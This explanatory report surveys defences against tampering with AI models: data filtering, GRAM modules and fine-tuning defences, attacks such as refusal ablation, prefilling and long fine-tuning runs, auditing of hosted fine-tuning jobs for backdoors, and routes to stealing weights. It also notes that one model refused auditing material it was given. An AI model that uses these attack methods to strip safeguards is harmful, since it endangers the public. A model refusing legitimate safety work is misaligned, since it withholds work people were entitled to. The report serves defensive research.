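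Later testing suggests that some of TAR's apparent safety comes from damage to the model. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on dangerous material and tested them every 100 steps. They multiplied each model's error rate on dangerous biology by its accuracy on general questions, so a model had to be both safe and capable to score well. The TAR model came last, behind several models with no special defence. Its error rate on the biology questions averaged 91.7%, compared with the 75% expected from guessing, and its general accuracy averaged only 14.4%. A model that does worse than guessing on both has probably stopped giving usable answers. Attackers don't want a broken model, so a collapse during an attack can count as a success for the defender. But the 12.6 points that Tamirisa and colleagues measured were lost before any attack.

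### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a model is hard, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word fragments. They trained one on all the data and others on versions without most of the text on dangerous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological weapons. A simple program then flagged documents in the training data that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of them. In the second stage, a small model trained partly on examples labelled by experts selected which flagged documents to discard. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.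 The researchers also tried a stricter version that discarded every flagged document. It removed a lot of harmless biology, but neither version noticeably reduced the models' abilities outside biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps, or 305 million word fragments, on the same papers that had supplied the key terms. The filtered models resisted throughout, for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it did with circuit breaking.

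A model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions just by picking the longest answer. To make sure they were measuring knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Attacks on the activations had some success with the ordinary multiple-choice format but not with the separate ratings, so the attacks may have improved the models' test-taking more than their knowledge of biology.

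The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right summary. An attacker could do the same by connecting the model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the supplied text, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the attacker needs a single fact, but less so if they need a model to find, explain and combine dozens of papers.

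The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping an attacker would have to correct its mistakes as well as fill the gaps in its knowledge. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. Perhaps even false papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary and style.

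All of these models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and none of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains, or learn it from the few dangerous documents the filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

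### Separating the dangerous parts

Filtering deprives everyone of the knowledge, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the dangerous material for approved users and another without it for the public, but training a large model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that produces both versions in a single training run. The work was a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic.

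GRAM adds small extra blocks of weights, or *modules*, to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. If *z* is what enters a layer's main block *E*₀, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the modules for virology and nuclear physics, the output is

*E*₀(*z*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*z*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*z*),

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the main weights and the virology module both contribute to its predictions. The training always updates the virology module, but it updates the main weights only some of the time (half the time, in the main experiment). Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the virology module. To release a model without that knowledge, the developer deletes the module. Setting *m*₁ to 0 would be enough on the developer's own service, but with open weights a downloader could simply set it back to 1.

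Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject about as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a small test with children's stories, where each module held one type of story, GRAM scored an average of 0.95 on the types it was meant to keep, and separate filtered models scored 0.96. GRAM also came close to filtering in a more realistic test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Producing five versions by filtering took five times as much computing as using GRAM.

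GRAM outperformed filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. A filter lets unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. With GRAM, the virology module had already specialised, so it picked up much of what the unlabelled virology text taught. The scores on the removed subjects were 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better. This matters because no developer can label trillions of word fragments perfectly. Real labelling errors may cause more trouble than missing labels, though, because they tend to cluster in the documents that are hardest to classify.

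There is less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues attacked their models by retraining them on only about half a million word fragments from each removed subject, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with MaxEnt regained most of what it had lost. The researchers say they were modelling a limited attacker, and they expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models. In their tests, filtering and GRAM both worked better in larger models, relative to ordinary models of the same size, but the larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subjects in absolute terms. The researchers don't yet know how GRAM interacts with the later training that produces a chatbot, and Anthropic has not used it in its commercial models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,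 nevertheless mentioned GRAM in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models as a possible way to make them safer.

Other researchers would release the whole model but lock a small safety component. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "partly protected" release, because users can still fine-tune most of the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's error. Where that effect is zero, the weight is not adjusted. The curve *x*³ has this property at *x* = 0, where it is flat. *Gradient Immunity* inserts a layer that does something similar with the model's activations *h*. The layer computes (*hNh*ᵀ)*h*, where *N* is a fixed block of numbers chosen so that *hN* is zero, or nearly so, for known harmful examples. Those examples then produce almost no adjustment to the weights before that layer, while harmless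 examples can still train the model. Another component reverses the layer's effect on the output, so the model otherwise behaves normally. In practice, the method uses a threshold to determine which examples to block.

Across six combinations of model and data, fine-tuning on harmful examples left the success rate of attacks close to where it had been before. This result depends on several assumptions:

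- The attacker cannot delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component.
- The attacker uses ordinary fine-tuning, on about 100 harmful examples and a single chip.
- The harmful examples resemble those the developer used to set up the component.

The first assumption seems unlikely to hold for a model that people can download in full, because someone who has all the numbers needed to run the model can copy them into software that leaves the component out. Huang and colleagues suggest that encryption or specially designed software might prevent this, but they did not build such a system. If the developer has to keep the component on its own machines, the model is no longer fully open. The component also interferes only with training, so it should have no effect on refusal ablation.

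### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when a harmful ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Dangerous biology fits this description fairly well. A model trained without the relevant papers is unlikely to identify which mutations let a virus spread through the air, and a filter can detect those papers by their distinctive vocabulary.

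Tendencies differ from facts because a model needs no specialist knowledge to be rude or to attempt an answer to a harmful request. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models of this kind and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues conclude from the available evidence that filtering out an entire scientific field can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow topic within a field does not. Results also depend on how developers filter, since a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective.

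Hacking looks like a bad candidate for filtering by this standard. Attacking a program requires understanding how it works, finding a mistake in it and writing code that exploits the mistake. Ordinary programming manuals teach most of this, and so do reports on how to fix security flaws. Removing the whole field would mean removing much of programming, which is one of the main things people pay for. Removing only texts about attacks would leave a model that programs well and could probably work out much of the rest, especially if it could run code and see the results. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the two.

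TAR and GRAM both did well on cybersecurity in the results above, but this is weak evidence against the problem just described. TAR cut the score on the WMDP security questions from 46.4% to 23.6%, and the score was still only 28.6% after attacks, but a model that fails these questions may still be able to break into a computer. When Tamirisa and colleagues measured what the model had retained, they excluded subjects related to the dangerous one, so their figures would not show damage to ordinary computing skills. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the text of security research papers, which is little evidence of whether the models could carry out an attack. They acknowledge that some abilities may overlap too much for any method to separate.

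### Attackers who train for longer

Researchers usually test a new defence against an attack of fixed length, but real attackers can keep going. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning, most published since 2025. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others, called "self-destructive", aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The researchers argue that all 15 protect against only a limited attacker. Some assume that the weights will change only slightly, for example, and two simulate a single step of an attack.

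They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. The attack was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the examples taking 3,375 steps. They let the attack run for longer but did not adapt it to each defence, so a determined attacker could probably do better. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, as TamperBench did.

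In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. But the smallest increase was only 0.022, so counting any increase as a success sets a low bar for the attacker, and comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. At the highest training speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. The defences also often failed to delay the attack much. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues had also found that most of the defended models in TamperBench did little better than the ordinary one.

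There were exceptions, such as a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness score of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On a Qwen model with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241, but general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, leaving the attacker with a badly damaged model. In other cases, the attack did not reduce general accuracy. For example, the harmfulness of Llama 2 with a defence called Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its general accuracy improved.

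Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and used one set of harmful examples, so the individual figures are uncertain. They did not test TAR, but they cite earlier work that overturned TAR's original results by changing details such as the random starting point, the training schedule or the data. They did not test models with filtered training data, so their results are not evidence against filtering.

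### Attacks without training

Most of these defences try to make fine-tuning fail, but attackers can also tamper with a model in other ways, such as refusal ablation. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried this on models protected by TAR or SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). SEAM, a self-destructive defence, trains a model so that any adjustment that improves its harmful answers worsens its ordinary ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on three standard test sets, before and after ablation, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights.

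| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave hardly any protection, presumably because ablation involves no training that could backfire. TAR held up better, though it is unclear by how much. Elsewhere in the same paper, ablation succeeds against TAR 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own version of TAR with simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, and it may differ from the original in other ways.

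These figures somewhat overstate how easily an attacker would succeed. The researchers made 96 ablated versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any one of them answered it. A single version picked at random succeeded against SEAM only 4% or 5% of the time. But an attacker can find the most effective versions by testing them on a few practice requests. With the best ten, success rates against SEAM were between 70% and 96%, almost as high as with all 96 versions.

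Kuo and colleagues also tested *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. On its own, prefilling raised the success rate by at most nine percentage points for the 8-billion-weight models, but it worked better on some smaller ones. They propose that developers include ablation among the attacks simulated during training. This reduced the success rates by 10% to 20%, which still leaves the attacker a good chance of succeeding.

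*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar pattern in three other models: an ordinary Qwen model with 9 billion weights, a small model whose developers had tried to build in safety from the start of training, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence. Harmful responses increased substantially both after refusal ablation and when the attacker combined prefilling with hostile standing instructions.

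Ablation and prefilling add no knowledge, so they should be much less useful against a filtered model, which may comply with harmful requests but has little of the knowledge needed to answer them.

### What resistance costs an attacker

Tamper resistance is best understood as the cost, *C*, of the cheapest attack that works on a particular model. A researcher who breaks the defence for $500 has shown that *C* is at most $500, but one who spends $50,000 and fails has not shown that *C* is above $50,000, because someone else may later find a cheaper method. The developer has to settle on a defence before release, and attackers can study it for years afterwards. *C* also has an upper limit, since an attacker with enough money could train a new model without any safeguards. No defence can therefore guarantee that a model will stay safe, even if it has survived every test so far.

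Computing is a small part of the cost of an attack. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they were meant to be fairly harmless. From this they estimate that suitable training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert time. Dangerous material is scarcer, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

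Defenders reply that a safeguard can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because they could train their own model instead. Huang and colleagues make the same argument for partly protected releases, which they design to resist attackers with one chip and a small set of examples. Most people who want to misuse a model are closer to these attackers than to a state weapons programme, and many will give up if the first few methods fail.

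This is a good argument for filtering. An amateur who removes the refusals from a filtered model still can't get the missing biology from it, and can't collect the papers and train the model on them. Filtering also keeps a company from accidentally restoring the knowledge when it fine-tunes the model for ordinary purposes.

The argument is much weaker for defences that only resist fine-tuning. Amateurs are the attackers most likely to use ablation, since it now takes only one command. A defence like SEAM may therefore inconvenience a skilled attacker who prefers fine-tuning but do little to stop an amateur. Amateurs can also wait for someone more skilled to publish an altered version. Such a release is less likely when dangerous knowledge was filtered out of the training data, because a group that has made the effort to assemble weapons data has little reason to share the result.

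## What can fine-tuning customers change in a hosted model?

Some companies that host a model let customers fine-tune it on their own data. A customer can use this to weaken the model's refusals, much as someone who has downloaded the weights can. But the change affects only a private version, which the host trains, stores and runs, so the host has several chances to prevent misuse.

### How fine-tuning services work

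Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* sets out a typical procedure:

1. The customer uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the reply the model should learn to give. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.
2. The customer picks a model and can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the examples.
3. Google trains an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights much like a LoRA add-on, and combines it with the original model.
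4. The customer receives an *endpoint*, an address to which their software can send prompts.

In the notation used earlier, the customer's prompts go to a model with weights *W* + *D*, but the customer sees neither *W* nor *D*. They can't access the activations either, which rules out steering and refusal ablation, and they can't remove filters that Google runs around the model. Everyone else still gets *W*, so a customer who trains a backdoor into the model can harm only the people who use that customer's version.

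Some services also offer *reinforcement fine-tuning*, in which the customer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the customer can write a scoring program or have another AI model score the answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to screen because the customer's file may contain no answers to inspect, so the host would have to work out what the scoring rule rewards.

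Customers could in principle add harmful knowledge as well as weaken refusals. But to add knowledge, they would need the same scarce data as any other attacker, and they would have to give it to a company that may inspect it.

### Where the host can intervene

The host can decide whom to serve before any training starts. Microsoft, for example, began selling reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in May 2026 with "gated" access. Identity checks make it harder for customers to return under another name after the host closes their accounts, but they reveal little about what a customer intends.

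The host can then check the data and the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on OpenAI models that customers tune through Microsoft's cloud. The first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if any exceeds a set severity. The second simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks its release if harmful replies are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

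Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused a job to fail and does not charge for it. This is fair to a company whose medical records triggered the filter by mistake, but it also lets a dishonest customer revise the data and try again for free. The four categories are broad, and none is specific to hacking or biological weapons.

Because the host runs the training, it can also modify the process, for instance by mixing examples of proper refusals into the customer's data or dropping the examples that look most damaging. Someone who trains a downloaded model can skip these steps.

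The host can monitor a tuned model in use, because an attacker who has weakened its refusals still has to send harmful requests to the host's machines. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label each request with a code for the person who made it. OpenAI may block a code linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity, and a business whose users repeatedly break the rules can lose access altogether. Google introduced similar codes for its Gemini models in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

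All these checks can flag harmless fine-tuning or miss attacks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same data and settings had passed before. OpenAI changed its system and told the customer to try again in a day or two. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking training examples and outputs one at a time is not enough to prevent misuse.

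### Losing safeguards by accident

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, including the ten-example attack mentioned earlier. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on popular, harmless datasets, the models complied with more harmful requests than before, though the increase was smaller than with harmful data.

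A plausible explanation is that training only rewards the model for matching the customer's examples. A travel company's examples might show thousands of helpful replies about flights and hardly any refusals. Little in that data trains the model to keep refusing, so the changes to its weights can make refusals weaker. Data that teaches a model to follow every instruction may weaken them more directly.

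The two models in those experiments are old, but the harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench also made newer open-weight models somewhat more harmful. Microsoft (2026) warns that a small amount of data can shift a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful. A company that checks only whether its tuned model answers customers correctly may therefore miss the change. Microsoft recommends running safety tests alongside the usual quality tests. A customer can do this without seeing the weights, by sending the same harmful requests to the original and tuned models and comparing the answers.

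### Auditing a whole fine-tuning job

A host could also examine the data and the model together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an AI agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. The agent could read the training data and send prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It decided when to stop investigating, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

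The researchers tested it on 13 models, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's service from versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were made with known attacks, and OpenAI's content filter had flagged little or nothing of consequence in their training data. The other five were trained on harmless datasets: two collections of general instructions and answers, a set of questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

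The researchers gave the auditor various combinations of tools and ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 of each model with each combination. Besides reading the data and questioning the models, the auditor could run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to an attack it suspected, have another model summarise the whole dataset, and write small programs. The table shows the share of attacks the auditor detected at different false-alarm rates for some of these combinations.

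| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and adapted tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Training data, both models, adapted tests, summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

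The standard test did poorly on its own because many of the altered models behave well until someone prompts them in the way the attacker planned. An auditor that has read the training data can often guess how to prompt the model that way and try it. With a backdoor, for example, the auditor identified the trigger from the data and then confirmed that the model gave harmful answers when it was present.

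The best result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, is less reliable than it looks. Each row of the table comes from 160 audits of attacks and 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one mistaken audit. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that mistake, the auditor would have caught about 10 of the 160 attacks instead of 90. The audits also used only five harmless datasets, which is very few compared with the variety that real customers upload.

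A more dependable approach was to run ten audits of the same job and have a final auditor review their reports and investigate further. With access to only the training data and the two models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. A single audit with these tools took several minutes and cost about $1, so ten cost about $10 before the final review. That is modest compared with the average fine-tuning job in the study, which cost about $120.

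The auditor caught every attack at least some of the time. It did worst on one whose training data looked like meaningless numbers. It also tended to miss a small amount of harmful data in a large file unless it had the summaries. The average counts all eight attacks equally, but a real attacker would presumably choose the one the auditor misses most often. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor with misleading training data and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

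Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or helpful. The researchers had labelled it harmless because nobody meant any harm, but its safeguards had weakened. A host has to decide whether to look for malicious customers or unsafe models. It might close a malicious customer's account, while an honest customer with an unsafe model needs only a warning and a chance to fix it. The auditor's score does not distinguish between the two. A skilled auditor can also find a jailbreak that would have worked on the original model.

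When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are mistaken. Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs a month, of which ten are malicious. At the rates above, the auditor would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones, so roughly 19 of every 20 flags would be mistaken. Staff could review the 105 or so flagged jobs each month, but the host could not reasonably ban customers based on a flag alone.

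Attackers can also try again after failing an audit. If each attempt had a 44% chance of passing, an attacker would need 2.3 attempts on average, for less than $300 at the study's prices. Audits are much more useful if the host also checks identities, because an attacker then needs a convincing new identity after each failure.

The auditor in the study was Claude Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. The researchers avoided the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. Egler and colleagues also expect better results from an auditor that can inspect the models' internals, which a host could easily allow because it holds both sets of weights.

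### Who still offers fine-tuning of closed models?

OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning service that the researchers used. It stopped admitting new organisations on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer start fine-tuning jobs from 2 July, and the remaining customers lose that ability on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The timetable gives no reason for the closure, but a customer guessed in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wanted to save money.

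Other large companies still offer it, as the table shows.

| Company | Closed models that customers can tune | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older GPT models | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement | Customers with "gated" access |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.8 Flash | Customers of its business cloud |
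| Amazon | Its own Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku | Customers of its cloud |

Microsoft will run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until October 2027. A Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Far more businesses use these models without fine-tuning.

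Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. In September 2026 it began a trial of reinforcement fine-tuning through its web console. It made fine-tuning of three Gemini 3 models generally available in October and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All four models are from its faster, cheaper ranges, and Google did not announce fine-tuning for the stronger Gemini 4 models when it released them that autumn.

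Amazon's selection of models for fine-tuning leans towards open weights. Of the 15 models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, seven are Amazon's own, seven are versions of the open-weight Llama, and one is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. In March 2026 Amazon added 12 more open-weight models to a separate service, SageMaker AI (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). The largest of these has about 120 billion weights.

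Google and Microsoft tune open-weight models for customers too. Microsoft's range includes Ministral-3B, a small model from Mistral. Microsoft reports that the property company CoStar chose it for search on a housing website because it was cheaper and faster than the leading models.

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Anyone can sign up, and the available models include Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights. Customers write the training procedure and Tinker runs it, so they don't have to rent and manage the many chips that such a large model needs. They can also download the tuned model. Thinking Machines Lab can inspect the data and test the model before the download, but afterwards it can't monitor or withdraw the model.

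### Do attackers move to open weights?

Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers could remove the safeguards from either kind just as easily and cheaply. This was a strong argument when a customer could tune a leading closed model for very little money. But it doesn't account for how the models were used after tuning. A customer with an altered GPT-3.5 Turbo still had to send every harmful request to OpenAI, while a person with an altered Llama 2 could use it in private.

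The argument is weaker now because most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are old or small. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the best open-weight models have probably overtaken it. An attacker who wants a capable model without refusals would therefore be better off downloading an open one, or an altered copy that someone else has published, than trying to get a suspicious file past Microsoft's checks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the main exceptions. If companies let any paying customer fine-tune their best models, malicious customers would become a serious concern again.

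Attackers who switch to open weights may still use a hosted service, particularly for models too large to train at home. The host can screen their data, but turning them away prevents less harm than it could at OpenAI, because they can take the same model to another host or rent chips and train it themselves. Screening probably works best against people who lack the skill to train the model themselves.

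Honest customers, who far outnumber malicious ones, are also moving to open-weight models. When a company tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, OpenAI tested the result for safety whether or not the company asked. If the company now downloads an open-weight model and tunes it on the same harmless data, it may weaken the model's refusals just as much, but it will find out only if it runs the test itself.

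## What could insiders and weight thieves do?

A company that runs a closed model on its own machines can screen its customers' data and watch how they use the model. Someone who steals the weights avoids this supervision and can do whatever a downloader of open weights can do, usually with a more capable model. An insider can instead alter the developer's own copy, and the change reaches everyone who uses the model.

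### Routes to the weights

The best-known study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

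Many of the methods are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that the company hasn't updated, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. An attacker might also plug in a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer, bribe or blackmail an engineer, or get an accomplice hired. Other methods include armed break-ins and military takeovers. Because an attacker needs only one way in, excellent protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

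RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Because the weight files are huge, developers can slow theft by building limits into the hardware on how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. A thief who first quantised the weights to a quarter of their size would still need nearly six days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

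RAND's list also includes *distillation*, in which someone trains their own model on another model's answers. The distiller never holds the original weights, and the copy may fall short of the original, but the distiller can train it without any safeguards. In September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026), American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. A company that only wants a competitive product may not need to steal the weights if it can copy a model's capabilities from its outputs.

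### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication; records of who uses sensitive files |
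| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

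Because some defences are expected to fail, SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

SL1 and SL2 are not designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Its experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious threat but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that let researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy its weights would ease this conflict.

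Opinions differed even more about SL4 and SL5, ranging from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, partly because a commercial model has to be reachable over the internet. It recommended developing new hardware and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026, but its publication doesn't show that any laboratory can meet it.

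The level each laboratory has reached is not public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights. The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though laboratories are increasingly likely to confine them to data centres. A laboratory that keeps weights on laptops does not meet even RAND's SL2 benchmark. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at lower levels.

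In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access and limits on outgoing data. RAND's higher security levels include both measures. But Anthropic did not design its protections to stop some of the attackers most likely to succeed: the most capable states, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights.

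### What people have taken so far

RAND cites two leaks of models that were leading at the time, Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, though it calls the second case arguable. Meta had given Llama's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. Because neither leak was a break-in, both are compatible with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed. They also suggest that every outside organisation with a copy adds to the risk of a leak.

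In the best-documented prosecution, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded them to a personal cloud account over roughly a year while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the department's account does not mention model weights.

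A judge later threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions because, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The seven convictions for theft stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day short of a year in prison, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution and a small fine. Ding's case shows that an insider could remove sensitive documents for months, but 2,000 pages are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights. The short sentence suggests that the threat of prison may not deter someone with access to a very valuable model.

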